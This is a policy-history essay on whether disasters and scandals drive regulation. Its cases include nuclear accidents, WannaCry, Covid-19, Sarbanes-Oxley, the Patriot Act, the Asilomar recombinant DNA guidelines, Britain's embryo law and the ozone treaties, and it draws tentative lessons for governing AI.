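On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people fled. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. President Carter set up a commission, and the American nuclear regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that December. Other governments studied the accident and changed some of their practices but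 did not negotiate a treaty. The IAEA began to offer expert safety reviews in 1982, but only to plants whose governments asked for them.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet government tried to conceal the accident until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. Within five months, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on giving other countries early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other afterwards. The IAEA could draft them quickly because it had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and because the Soviet Union was already a member.

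Chernobyl was a scandal as well as a disaster because the Soviet government kept quiet about it. The notification convention addressed that silence, but did not set standards for reactor design.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but led only to a non-binding action plan. The easiest promises had already become law about 25 years earlier, in the notification and assistance conventions. Those that remained, such as binding safety standards for every country's reactors, would have demanded more of governments.

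The sequence also shows that a scandal's apparent effects depend heavily on when someone checks for them. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators formed an association modelled on the American inspection body created in response to Three Mile Island. Someone looking for international effects of Three Mile Island in 1980 would have found almost none, although the American body that later served as the model already existed.

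### WannaCry and Covid-19

In May 2017 the ransomware program WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking files and demanding payment. It disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. A researcher stopped the program that evening by buying a web domain. Chatham House, a London research institute, studied the attack and two other past crises for lessons about AI. Britain centralised its response to such attacks afterwards, but very little changed internationally, because no international body had authority over the problem or a procedure ready.

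Covid-19 did far more harm. Governments have reported more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, and earlier outbreaks had given warning. SARS in 2003 led governments to strengthen international disease-reporting rules in 2005. The 2014 Ebola outbreak led to calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. In December 2021 the WHO's member states agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. It has no direct means of enforcement, the United States did not take part, and negotiators left the details of sharing pathogen samples unsettled.

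| Event | Harm in other countries | International body | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | IAEA | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | IAEA | Two conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | IAEA | Non-binding action plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Computers in 100 countries | None with authority | Very little |
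| Covid-19, from 2019 | Worldwide | WHO | Pandemic Agreement in 2025, without enforcement |

The amount of harm does not determine the strength or speed of the response. Covid-19 killed vastly more people than Chernobyl, yet the pandemic agreement took years longer than the nuclear one and left more undone. Negotiators also wanted different things from governments in the two cases. Early notification requires a government to report an accident when it would rather not. The pandemic negotiators wanted rich countries to share vaccines that their own voters were waiting for.

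### Two lists of conditions

The Option Space concludes that an event is most likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold:

1. A body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists.
2. The evidence of what caused the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political interests point the same way.
5. Somebody has a workable solution ready.

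Chatham House names four factors in whether a crisis leads to lasting reform. People have to see the event as a collective crisis rather than an isolated failure. Some authority has to be able to act quickly, and others have to accept its right to do so. The laws, forums or emergency procedures it would use must already exist. And enough of the important participants must have an interest in keeping the reform. Chatham House drew these factors from WannaCry, Covid-19 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. After the financial crisis, governments made the G20, a forum of large economies, their main venue for economic cooperation and agreed tougher capital rules for banks.

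The two lists agree most closely on existing institutions. Chatham House gives three versions of its four conditions in the same chapter, and an existing institution is the only condition in all three. Harm that falls equally on the major powers appears in two versions, and accepted technical expertise only in the last. But an existing institution is not enough, since the IAEA existed before Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and the WHO before Covid-19.

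Both lists rest on a few hand-picked cases. The Option Space picked well-documented events that people often mention in debates about AI, including the ozone treaties. Chatham House picked three crises to illustrate three styles of response. Both included disappointing results, so they avoided the mistake of studying only successes. But five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and we can learn little from a handful of cases about which of the five matter. The analysts also knew the outcomes when they judged whether each condition held. This is a particular problem for political alignment, because the usual evidence that governments' interests were aligned is that they reached an agreement.

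The Option Space describes its list as "a rough map of what might matter". The list can reasonably be used as a set of questions to ask about a new event, but not to work out the odds.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the case against crisis laws

Even when a scandal changes the rules, it may make them worse. The best-known argument for this concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of its requirements. The Act required companies to fill their audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the accounts, entirely with independent directors. It barred companies from buying a range of consulting services from their own auditor and from lending money to their executives,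 and it required top executives to certify the accounts personally.

Romano argued that research already available to Congress gave little reason to expect these measures to work. She collected 16 studies of independent audit committees. Ten found that complete independence did not improve a company's performance or the honesty of its accounts, and one gave inconsistent results. Five reported a benefit, but she considered three of those unreliable. A few studies suggested that a financial expert on the committee did more good than complete independence. The Act required independence, but companies only had to disclose whether they had an expert. She found the research on the consulting ban no more encouraging.

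She blamed the circumstances in which Congress acted. The House had passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate did not act on it until WorldCom went bankrupt in July, with elections due that autumn. The share of Americans with a lot of confidence in big business had dropped from 28 to 20 per cent in a year. Accountants and business groups, who would normally have fought the bill, had lost their influence. Republicans dropped their own version because they feared voters would see them as obstructing reform. Senator Phil Gramm, who voted for the Act reluctantly, said, "It's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy." The ban on loans to executives was added by amendment on the Senate floor, without debate, although both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose such loans.

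Most of the Act's ideas were old. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, spent years trying to ban auditors from consulting for their clients but settled for a partial ban in November 2000. Less than two years later, the Act banned two services that he had been forced to leave out.

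A law is not flawed just because it uses an old idea that has little to do with the scandal. The proof of efficacy that Congress required in 1962 had little to do with thalidomide either. Romano's stronger complaint is that nobody in Congress had to defend the old ideas against the evidence.

Her evidence has limits. She did not challenge the whole Act, which also created a board to oversee auditors and required companies to disclose more of the debts they kept off their balance sheets. The studies compared companies that had mostly chosen their own arrangements, so, as she acknowledged, they cannot establish cause. More importantly, she did not compare crisis laws with laws that Congress passed in calm periods, so she could not show that crises make legislation worse. She described a futures trading law of 1921 and the securities laws of the 1930s as equally poor solutions to the problems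 of their time, but those were crisis laws too. A crisis clearly improved the drug bill, to which Congress added a safety review after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

Romano also thought that financial turmoil was necessary but not sufficient for market regulation. In October 1987, the stock market had its largest one-day fall up to that time, and the SEC tried to use the crash to gain power over financial derivatives, which it had wanted for decades. It failed because the congressional committees that oversaw the existing regulators defended their jurisdiction. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law review article covering American laws from 1913 to 2020, disputes that turmoil is necessary. It argues that crises are only one kind of unpredictable event that leads to major financial laws, along with events such as close elections and a merger of giant banks.

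### Expiry dates and the return of the lobbyists

Romano proposed turning the four requirements into defaults that shareholders could vote to drop, or leaving these matters to the states. For emergency laws in general, she recommended a clause that forces a later review, such as an expiry date. Without one, a mistake in a statute is hard to correct, because amending a statute is far harder for Congress than revising a rule is for an agency. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano made the same case about the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. She added that regulators should experiment with rules before making them permanent.

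The law professor John Coffee saw a different danger in the years after a crisis. Coffee, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, begins with the same pattern as Romano. Commentators have long noted that securities reform seems to pass only after a market crash, and they trace this back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. (The most famous law of that episode is an awkward example. As Hail and colleagues point out, Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, and the crash came in September and October.)

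Coffee's 2012 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance argues that reforms weaken after a crisis ends, a pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A political entrepreneur gets a reform passed, regulators implement it with growing hesitation and enforce it half-heartedly, and Congress eventually weakens it. Measures against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, are especially likely to be weakened. Even groups that normally represent investors may side with the banks, because limiting this risk can reduce lending and employment. By 2012, regulators or Congress had already significantly relaxed the Dodd-Frank rules on executive pay.

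Coffee (2018) reported that almost every change in American financial regulation since 2012 had loosened the rules. Lawmakers had cut back the stress test, in which a regulator checks whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. Coffee thought the test might have been the most useful part of Dodd-Frank. A list of new laws will miss most of this loosening, since much of it happens in agency rulebooks and enforcement decisions. Hail and colleagues found only 13 clear cases of deregulation across all the countries and years they studied.

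Romano and Coffee both think reform tends to follow a crisis, but they differ about what happens once the public stops paying attention. Romano expects legislators to deliberate better when nobody is rushing them. Coffee thinks the people still paying attention by then are mostly those the rules restrict, so an expiry date would let them end a good rule by blocking its renewal. Both effects probably occur, and which one dominates will depend on who is organised in each field.

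### The Patriot Act

The Patriot Act of 2001 is a partial test of expiry dates and a clear example of a crisis turning existing proposals into law. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers, but Congress left most of them out of the law it passed in 1996. Within about ten days of the September 11 attacks, the Justice Department had a draft of the bill ready. The Senate approved the Patriot Act 98 to 1, and President Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

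Parts of the Act responded to the attacks, such as the clauses that made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information. Other parts went much further, including one that let police investigating any federal crime search a home and tell the owner later. Investigators have since used that power mostly in drug cases.

Romano gives a more extreme example from the following year. A bill to limit money in election campaigns had stalled in Congress until its supporters used Enron's collapse to get it passed. Enron had donated to politicians, but nobody claimed that the donations had caused its bankruptcy.

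Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, parts of the Patriot Act were set to expire. The end of 2005 was the deadline for 16 sections, most of them on surveillance. In early 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It set new deadlines for the other two, including the section that the National Security Agency would use to collect Americans' phone records, and renewed both again in 2010 and 2011. The deadlines forced a vote every few years, but Congress ended the bulk collection only in 2015, after Snowden had revealed it to the public.

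## When have rules come before the harm?

The drug laws, the intelligence committees and Sarbanes-Oxley all followed poisonings, abuses or frauds, even when they had been drafted earlier. People who think governments can act sooner usually cite the 1970s limits on gene splicing, Britain's law on embryo research, the ozone treaties, and the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on blinding lasers. These rules all came before the harm they were meant to prevent, but such rules can still need a shock to get them started, even if the shock hurts nobody.

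### An experiment that alarmed a colleague

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish behave like tumour cells, and nobody knew what a gut bacterium carrying its genes might do. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn.

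Pollack had some reason to worry. The makers of the first polio vaccine had grown it in monkey kidney cells, and around 1960 researchers found that some batches contained SV40, a monkey virus. Studies of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, but virologists had learned from the episode that such a virus could reach many people by accident. Laboratory infections had also killed researchers. When Berg consulted virologists at the NIH, he met them in a building dedicated to scientists who had died of such infections.

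Splicing became much easier in 1972, when Berg's student Janet Mertz found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. DNA joined from different sources is called recombinant DNA. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and a colleague had used EcoRI to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The next morning the participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

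The Academy turned to Berg, who invited a few colleagues to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. That July they published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The other would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The group also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would prevent some worthwhile research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists observed the pause universally,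 although many protested.

British support for the pause had a more direct cause. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes how a visiting technician caught smallpox at a London laboratory in March 1973 and passed it on. Two people died. The outbreak had nothing to do with gene splicing, but it had shown people what a laboratory escape looks like. The public was still worried the following year, when the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments named in the letter.

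The exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972 was also recent and may have made the public less willing to trust scientists, but neither the 1974 letter nor the report of the meeting that followed mentions it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a 2025 history, gives more weight to the 1960s, when writers had already argued about cloning and redesigning human beings, so the debate was well under way when the new technique appeared.

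### Asilomar and the scale of containment

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They had come to decide whether the pause should end, but they agreed on little beyond that purpose. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the pause without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the NIH, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a law professor explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, and added that the Department of Labor might end up writing their safety rules. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

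Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. Participants could then argue over categories instead of a ban. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
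|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
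| High | Work that could produce a severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air, bacteria proved unable to spread |

The weakened bacteria were a second barrier. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, urged his colleagues to breed strains that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would not matter much. Researchers who showed that a strain was safer could do the same experiment in a less elaborate room. The conference advised against some experiments for the time being because they were too dangerous for any existing room. These included cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

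Berg and colleagues admitted that their risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted the standards to be strictest at the beginning and change as evidence came in. At the final session, with lunch approaching, Berg called for a show of hands on a text the organisers had written overnight. Four or five people, including Watson, voted against it.

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. Turning it into permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. The committee's first full draft was weaker than the Asilomar statement, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened its draft in December, and Donald Fredrickson, who had become the NIH's director that summer, issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. He preferred guidelines to regulations because he could revise them quickly.

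The guidelines bound only the NIH's own staff and the researchers it funded. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that companies without NIH money complied voluntarily. Peterson's account suggests this was less voluntary, because the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines.

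### The bills of 1977 and the later relaxation

The scientists had hoped that Asilomar would calm the public. Instead, according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject began to print frightening headlines, and within two months Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings. One critic compared the scientists to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would legislate in some form, though it was still unclear how broad and strict the law would be.

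Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. One fairly modest bill would have extended the NIH's safety rules to private laboratories for two years, as Zimmerman explained to a House subcommittee in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. Kennedy's bill went further. In June 1977, 137 scientists at that year's New Hampshire conference wrote to Congress to oppose it, Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports, after several of the people who had first called for caution concluded that they had greatly overestimated the danger. Kennedy put off action in September. Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones, such as the ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, had adopted that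 year. House and Senate bills still differed on this point in June 1978, according to the Harvard Crimson. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) adds, as a smaller reason, that the chairmen of the House committee and its subcommittee disliked each other.

The best argument for the bills had been getting weaker. A lobbyist for a drug law could cite deaths, but supporters of these bills had only a hypothesis that the experiments could be dangerous. In January 1977 Singer (1977) reminded California's legislators that nobody had yet shown that the experiments could produce a dangerous organism. Participants in workshops that year and the next reviewed the evidence and concluded that the worst fears were unlikely to come true.

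The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978, then loosened them rapidly in the early 1980s. By then some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Congressional Research Service (1982) reported a widespread belief that the early estimates had been exaggerated. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, judges in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most.

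Usually nobody can tell whether an early rule prevented a harm or guarded against one that was never coming. Here there is some evidence, because laboratories later did far more of this work under much looser rules without causing a new epidemic. The danger from the ordinary experiments was probably small from the start. That does not make the pause a mistake, because in 1974 even the people best placed to judge the risk did not know how large it was.

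### What the scientists left off the agenda

The best-known criticism of Asilomar concerns the subjects its organisers excluded. Opening the meeting, David Baltimore called biological warfare a very serious issue but said the conference was not designed to deal with it. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) shows that the organisers chose to exclude it. One of the three working groups had written that military use might be the greatest hazard of all and had asked for an international treaty forbidding it, but the organisers left that passage out of the final statement. Baltimore explained that some participants saw it as a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not there.

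An existing treaty partly covered the gap. The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972, came into force a month after Asilomar, and in 1980 its members confirmed that it applied to recombinant DNA. But the convention had no means of inspection, and the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to make weapons with the technique before the scientists met in California. A statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped it. The omission matters more as evidence about the method, because the scientists declined to discuss the one use of the technology that somebody was already pursuing to cause harm.

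The meeting spent little more time on ethics. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that it dealt with "the means, not the ends". Berg chose the guests himself, and none came from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists that wanted the public involved. The group sent an open letter, but the conference did not formally discuss it. In an email quoted by Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control of dangerous research, the historian Susan Wright says she thinks the organisers had to leave out military, industrial and medical uses because they wanted to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls.

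In an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, the convener of a 25th-anniversary meeting on the 1975 Asilomar conference reports that participants broadly agreed the conference had succeeded only because its organisers limited it to safety. This is plausible, since 150 people needed three and a half days and a rushed vote to agree even on safety. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should regulate themselves. But because its agenda was so narrow, the conference is much better evidence that they can agree on laboratory safety than that they can decide what a technology is for.

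Recombinant DNA did involve something of a shock. Boyer's announcement showed what gene splicing could do, and it moved people who already knew about contaminated vaccine and dead colleagues. But nobody had exposed any wrongdoing, and the technique had hurt no one.

### Embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The treatment often produced more embryos than doctors could safely transfer, so scientists now had living human embryos in a dish, and no law governed what they could do with them.

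The British government set up a committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and it reported in July 1984. It mainly recommended a statutory licensing authority to control fertility treatment and embryo research. Under its proposals, a licensed scientist could study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and keeping one alive in the laboratory any longer would be a crime. The committee chose that limit because the primitive streak, a line of cells that is the first sign of a body taking shape, appears at about 15 days. Until roughly then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to say that it is already one particular person. Development is gradual, and the committee knew that any single day was partly arbitrary. Warnock defended a fixed number because everybody can count to fourteen. Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four more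 objected to creating embryos for research.

The limit came long before researchers could reach it. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for anywhere near two weeks. Researchers reached 12 or 13 days only in 2016, and then stopped because of the limit.

Parliament took six years to act on this part of the report, and nearly did the opposite. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by the former minister Enoch Powell to prohibit embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Scientists and doctors set up a voluntary licensing body that year and began to campaign. In April 1990, a few days before the decisive vote, researchers announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. The Commons then voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology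 Act became law that November.

Parliament acted much faster on another of Warnock's recommendations. In January 1985 newspapers reported that a woman named Kim Cotton had given birth to a baby for a couple abroad, who had paid for it through a commercial agency. The committee had recommended banning such agencies, and Parliament did so that July. The ban became law within a year of the report, while the same report's proposal on embryo research, which had no scandal behind it, took more than six. This is only one comparison, and surrogacy agencies had fewer defenders than embryo research, but the difference supports the modest claim that scandals speed up reform.

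A famous birth was not enough to produce a law, either. In 1979 an advisory board to the American government also concluded that research on embryos up to 14 days old could be acceptable. The government let the board lapse the following year, and Congress never enacted the board's limit.

The shock in the British case was a harmless demonstration of a new capability, the birth of a healthy baby. Whether the Act came before the harm depends on one's view of embryos. People who believe that an embryo is a person from conception thought that scientists were already killing people in the 1980s and that the Act made this legal. It is more accurate to say that Parliament settled a moral dispute before the technology had advanced enough to make it worse.

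### A theory about spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the earth from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland had not observed any loss of ozone.

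The Option Space writes that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years after this, which is roughly true of international limits but not of domestic ones. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Governments adopted these rules in anticipation of harm, on the strength of a theory. The rules were also cheap to follow, because a pump or another gas could usually do the same job.

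Negotiations for a treaty began in 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme. The countries that had banned sprays wanted everyone else to ban them. The European Community, which had capped its capacity to produce CFCs but still had plenty to spare, wanted a worldwide cap. Neither side gave way, and the Vienna Convention, which they agreed on 22 March 1985, committed governments to research, monitoring and exchange of information but did not require anyone to reduce CFCs. The delegates also resolved to keep working on a protocol that would control CFCs, and to aim for 1987.

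Eight weeks later, on 16 May, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone levels over their station were more than a third lower than in earlier decades. The press soon called it the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

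### Did the hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

The Option Space calls the ozone hole a warning shot that created public and political urgency, and argues that it worked only because a forum, substitute chemicals and a treaty design were already available. On this reading, the Montreal Protocol is a model of how an alarming event gives people who have prepared a chance to act.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave a different account in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). During the negotiations, scientists did not yet know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, and others blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Computer models of the global atmosphere had not predicted it. According to Benedick, negotiators therefore left the hole out of the talks and relied on the models, which forecast modest ozone losses over many decades if CFC production kept growing.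 He saw the protocol as a decision to act under uncertainty, before anyone had proved harm.

The dates support Benedick on several points. Governments had set their 1987 target before the ozone hole became public knowledge. By the end of 1986 the United States had proposed a freeze followed by a nearly complete phase-out, and the 50 per cent cut was a compromise between that and a much weaker European position. The evidence that established the hole's cause came too late to affect the text. In August and September 1987, scientists flew aircraft from Chile through the hole and found high levels of reactive chlorine where the ozone was disappearing, but they announced the results two weeks after the signing.

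Benedick, however, was describing his own achievement, much as the law professor David Cavers was with the drug law of 1938, and negotiators look better if their treaty came from foresight rather than panic. Ministers would also have read about the hole in the newspapers even though it was left out of the formal talks, and after 1985 it was much harder to argue that the ozone layer was too robust to worry about. Governments had agreed to no controls in three years of talks before the hole was reported, but they agreed to a 50 per cent cut within two years afterwards. The hole probably made them readier to accept the cut, though it wasn't the source of the idea, the forum or the deadline.

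The ozone hole's influence is much clearer after 1987. Once scientists had established the cause, it was obvious that halving CFCs would not close the hole. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries make the change. The Option Space lists the fund among the solutions in place beforehand. The original protocol therefore came from foresight, with some help from a shock, and the phase-out was a response to damage that scientists had measured.

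### Why DuPont changed its mind

In September 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would support international limits on their growth, after years of disputing the science. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it knew of promising compounds, but it expected them to take about five years to bring to market and to cost much more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. The Option Space attributes the announcement to profitable alternatives that DuPont had already developed, which simplifies the order of events.

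So the prospect of regulation encouraged companies to develop substitutes at least as much as having substitutes made regulation acceptable. DuPont had other reasons too. An environmental group had sued the American government over CFCs, and a court settlement required officials to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate. An American company facing rules at home would want its European competitors to face them too. A large scientific assessment that year had forecast serious ozone losses if production kept rising. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason mattered.

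DuPont did not want a fast phase-out of CFCs, as it would have if it had simply found a more profitable product. In early March 1988 it refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not justify it. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern half of the world. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop production. Its first change of position came mostly from expected regulation, and this second one mostly from measured damage.

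### Bombs in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and the Moon. Nobody had yet put one in either place. The Option Space mentions the treaty among agreements that governments negotiated before a major disaster.

But governments had already had several frights. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion knocked out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation it left behind crippled several satellites, including Britain's first. The Cuban missile crisis followed three months later. In 1963 the two superpowers agreed to stop nuclear tests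 in space, and the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The 1967 treaty turned that resolution into law.

The promise was also easy to make. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, is hard to maintain, and may come down in the wrong place. Ground-based missiles did the job better, and the treaty put no limit on missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. The Soviet Union was meanwhile testing a weapon that would enter orbit and descend before completing a full circuit, and American officials decided that the treaty did not forbid it. Governments gave up an option that neither side much wanted, after a demonstration that had damaged property but killed no one.

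### Lasers that blind

By the 1980s several armies were developing lasers that could damage eyes at long range. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, but few governments were interested. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, brought together eye doctors, lawyers, psychologists and military experts to establish what such weapons would do. They concluded that an ordinary soldier could permanently blind people instantly, silently and from far away, and that the injury was untreatable. Campaigners joined the call for a ban, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes.

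The United States had opposed a ban on blinding lasers but changed its policy in September 1995. On 13 October, governments adopted a protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, as well as selling or giving them to anyone.

No army had used blinding lasers on any scale, and there had been no famous massacre or photograph. But British warships had carried lasers to dazzle enemy pilots in the Falklands war of 1982, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. People also remembered the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, so nobody needed to explain why mass blindness would be terrible.

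The protocol is narrower than its reputation suggests. It allows lasers that dazzle temporarily, does not cover accidental blindness from laser rangefinders or target markers, and has no inspection system. Armies gave up a weapon of modest value and kept the lasers they relied on. Even so, this is a clearer case of foresight than any of the others except the Vienna Convention, because the campaign began with a prediction of what the weapon would do, and the ban came before the weapon had been tested in war.

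### From foresight to shock

These rules can be put in rough order, starting with those that relied most on prediction.

| Rule | What people had seen beforehand | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | A theory and computer models | None observed |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Prototypes and a weapon on sale | No wide use |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Successful gene splicing | None from splicing, though other germs had escaped from laboratories |
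| Embryology Act, 1990 | The first IVF birth | None, unless embryo research is itself a harm |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The same models, and an ozone hole of unknown cause | Measured loss of ozone, no known victims |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Sputnik, Starfish Prime and the missile crisis | Damaged satellites |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. The Embryology Act would rank higher if the test were how far the rule preceded the technology, since the 14-day limit restrained nobody for three decades. The Montreal Protocol would move up if Benedick is right that the ozone hole played no part, and its 1990 phase-out would go below everything else. The Vienna Convention, at the top, relied only on prediction, and it is the only one of the six that did not require anybody to stop doing anything.

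## What made early rules possible, and where did they fail?

All the early rules except the Vienna Convention restricted somebody, and circumstances helped the people who wrote them. Eight of those circumstances are worth checking against attempts that fell short.

Rules are easier to establish when a field has a choke point, a single body such as a funder or licensing office whose money or approval nearly everyone needs. The NIH could be one for gene splicing because it paid for so much of the work. It also helps if the field is small and its members know one another, as the biologists at Asilomar did. If little money depends on a technology yet, few companies will lobby to keep it unrestricted. An affordable substitute lets people obey a rule without giving up much, as when makers of spray cans replaced CFCs with a pump.

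With some dangers, such as blinding lasers, anyone can see how the harm would happen without a computer model. Negotiators save years if they already have a forum that all sides trust, as the ozone negotiators had in the United Nations Environment Programme. Rivals may each gain from restraint if it binds the others too, which is one reason DuPont could support limits that also covered its European competitors. A recent scandal in a related field can also make people readier to believe in a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

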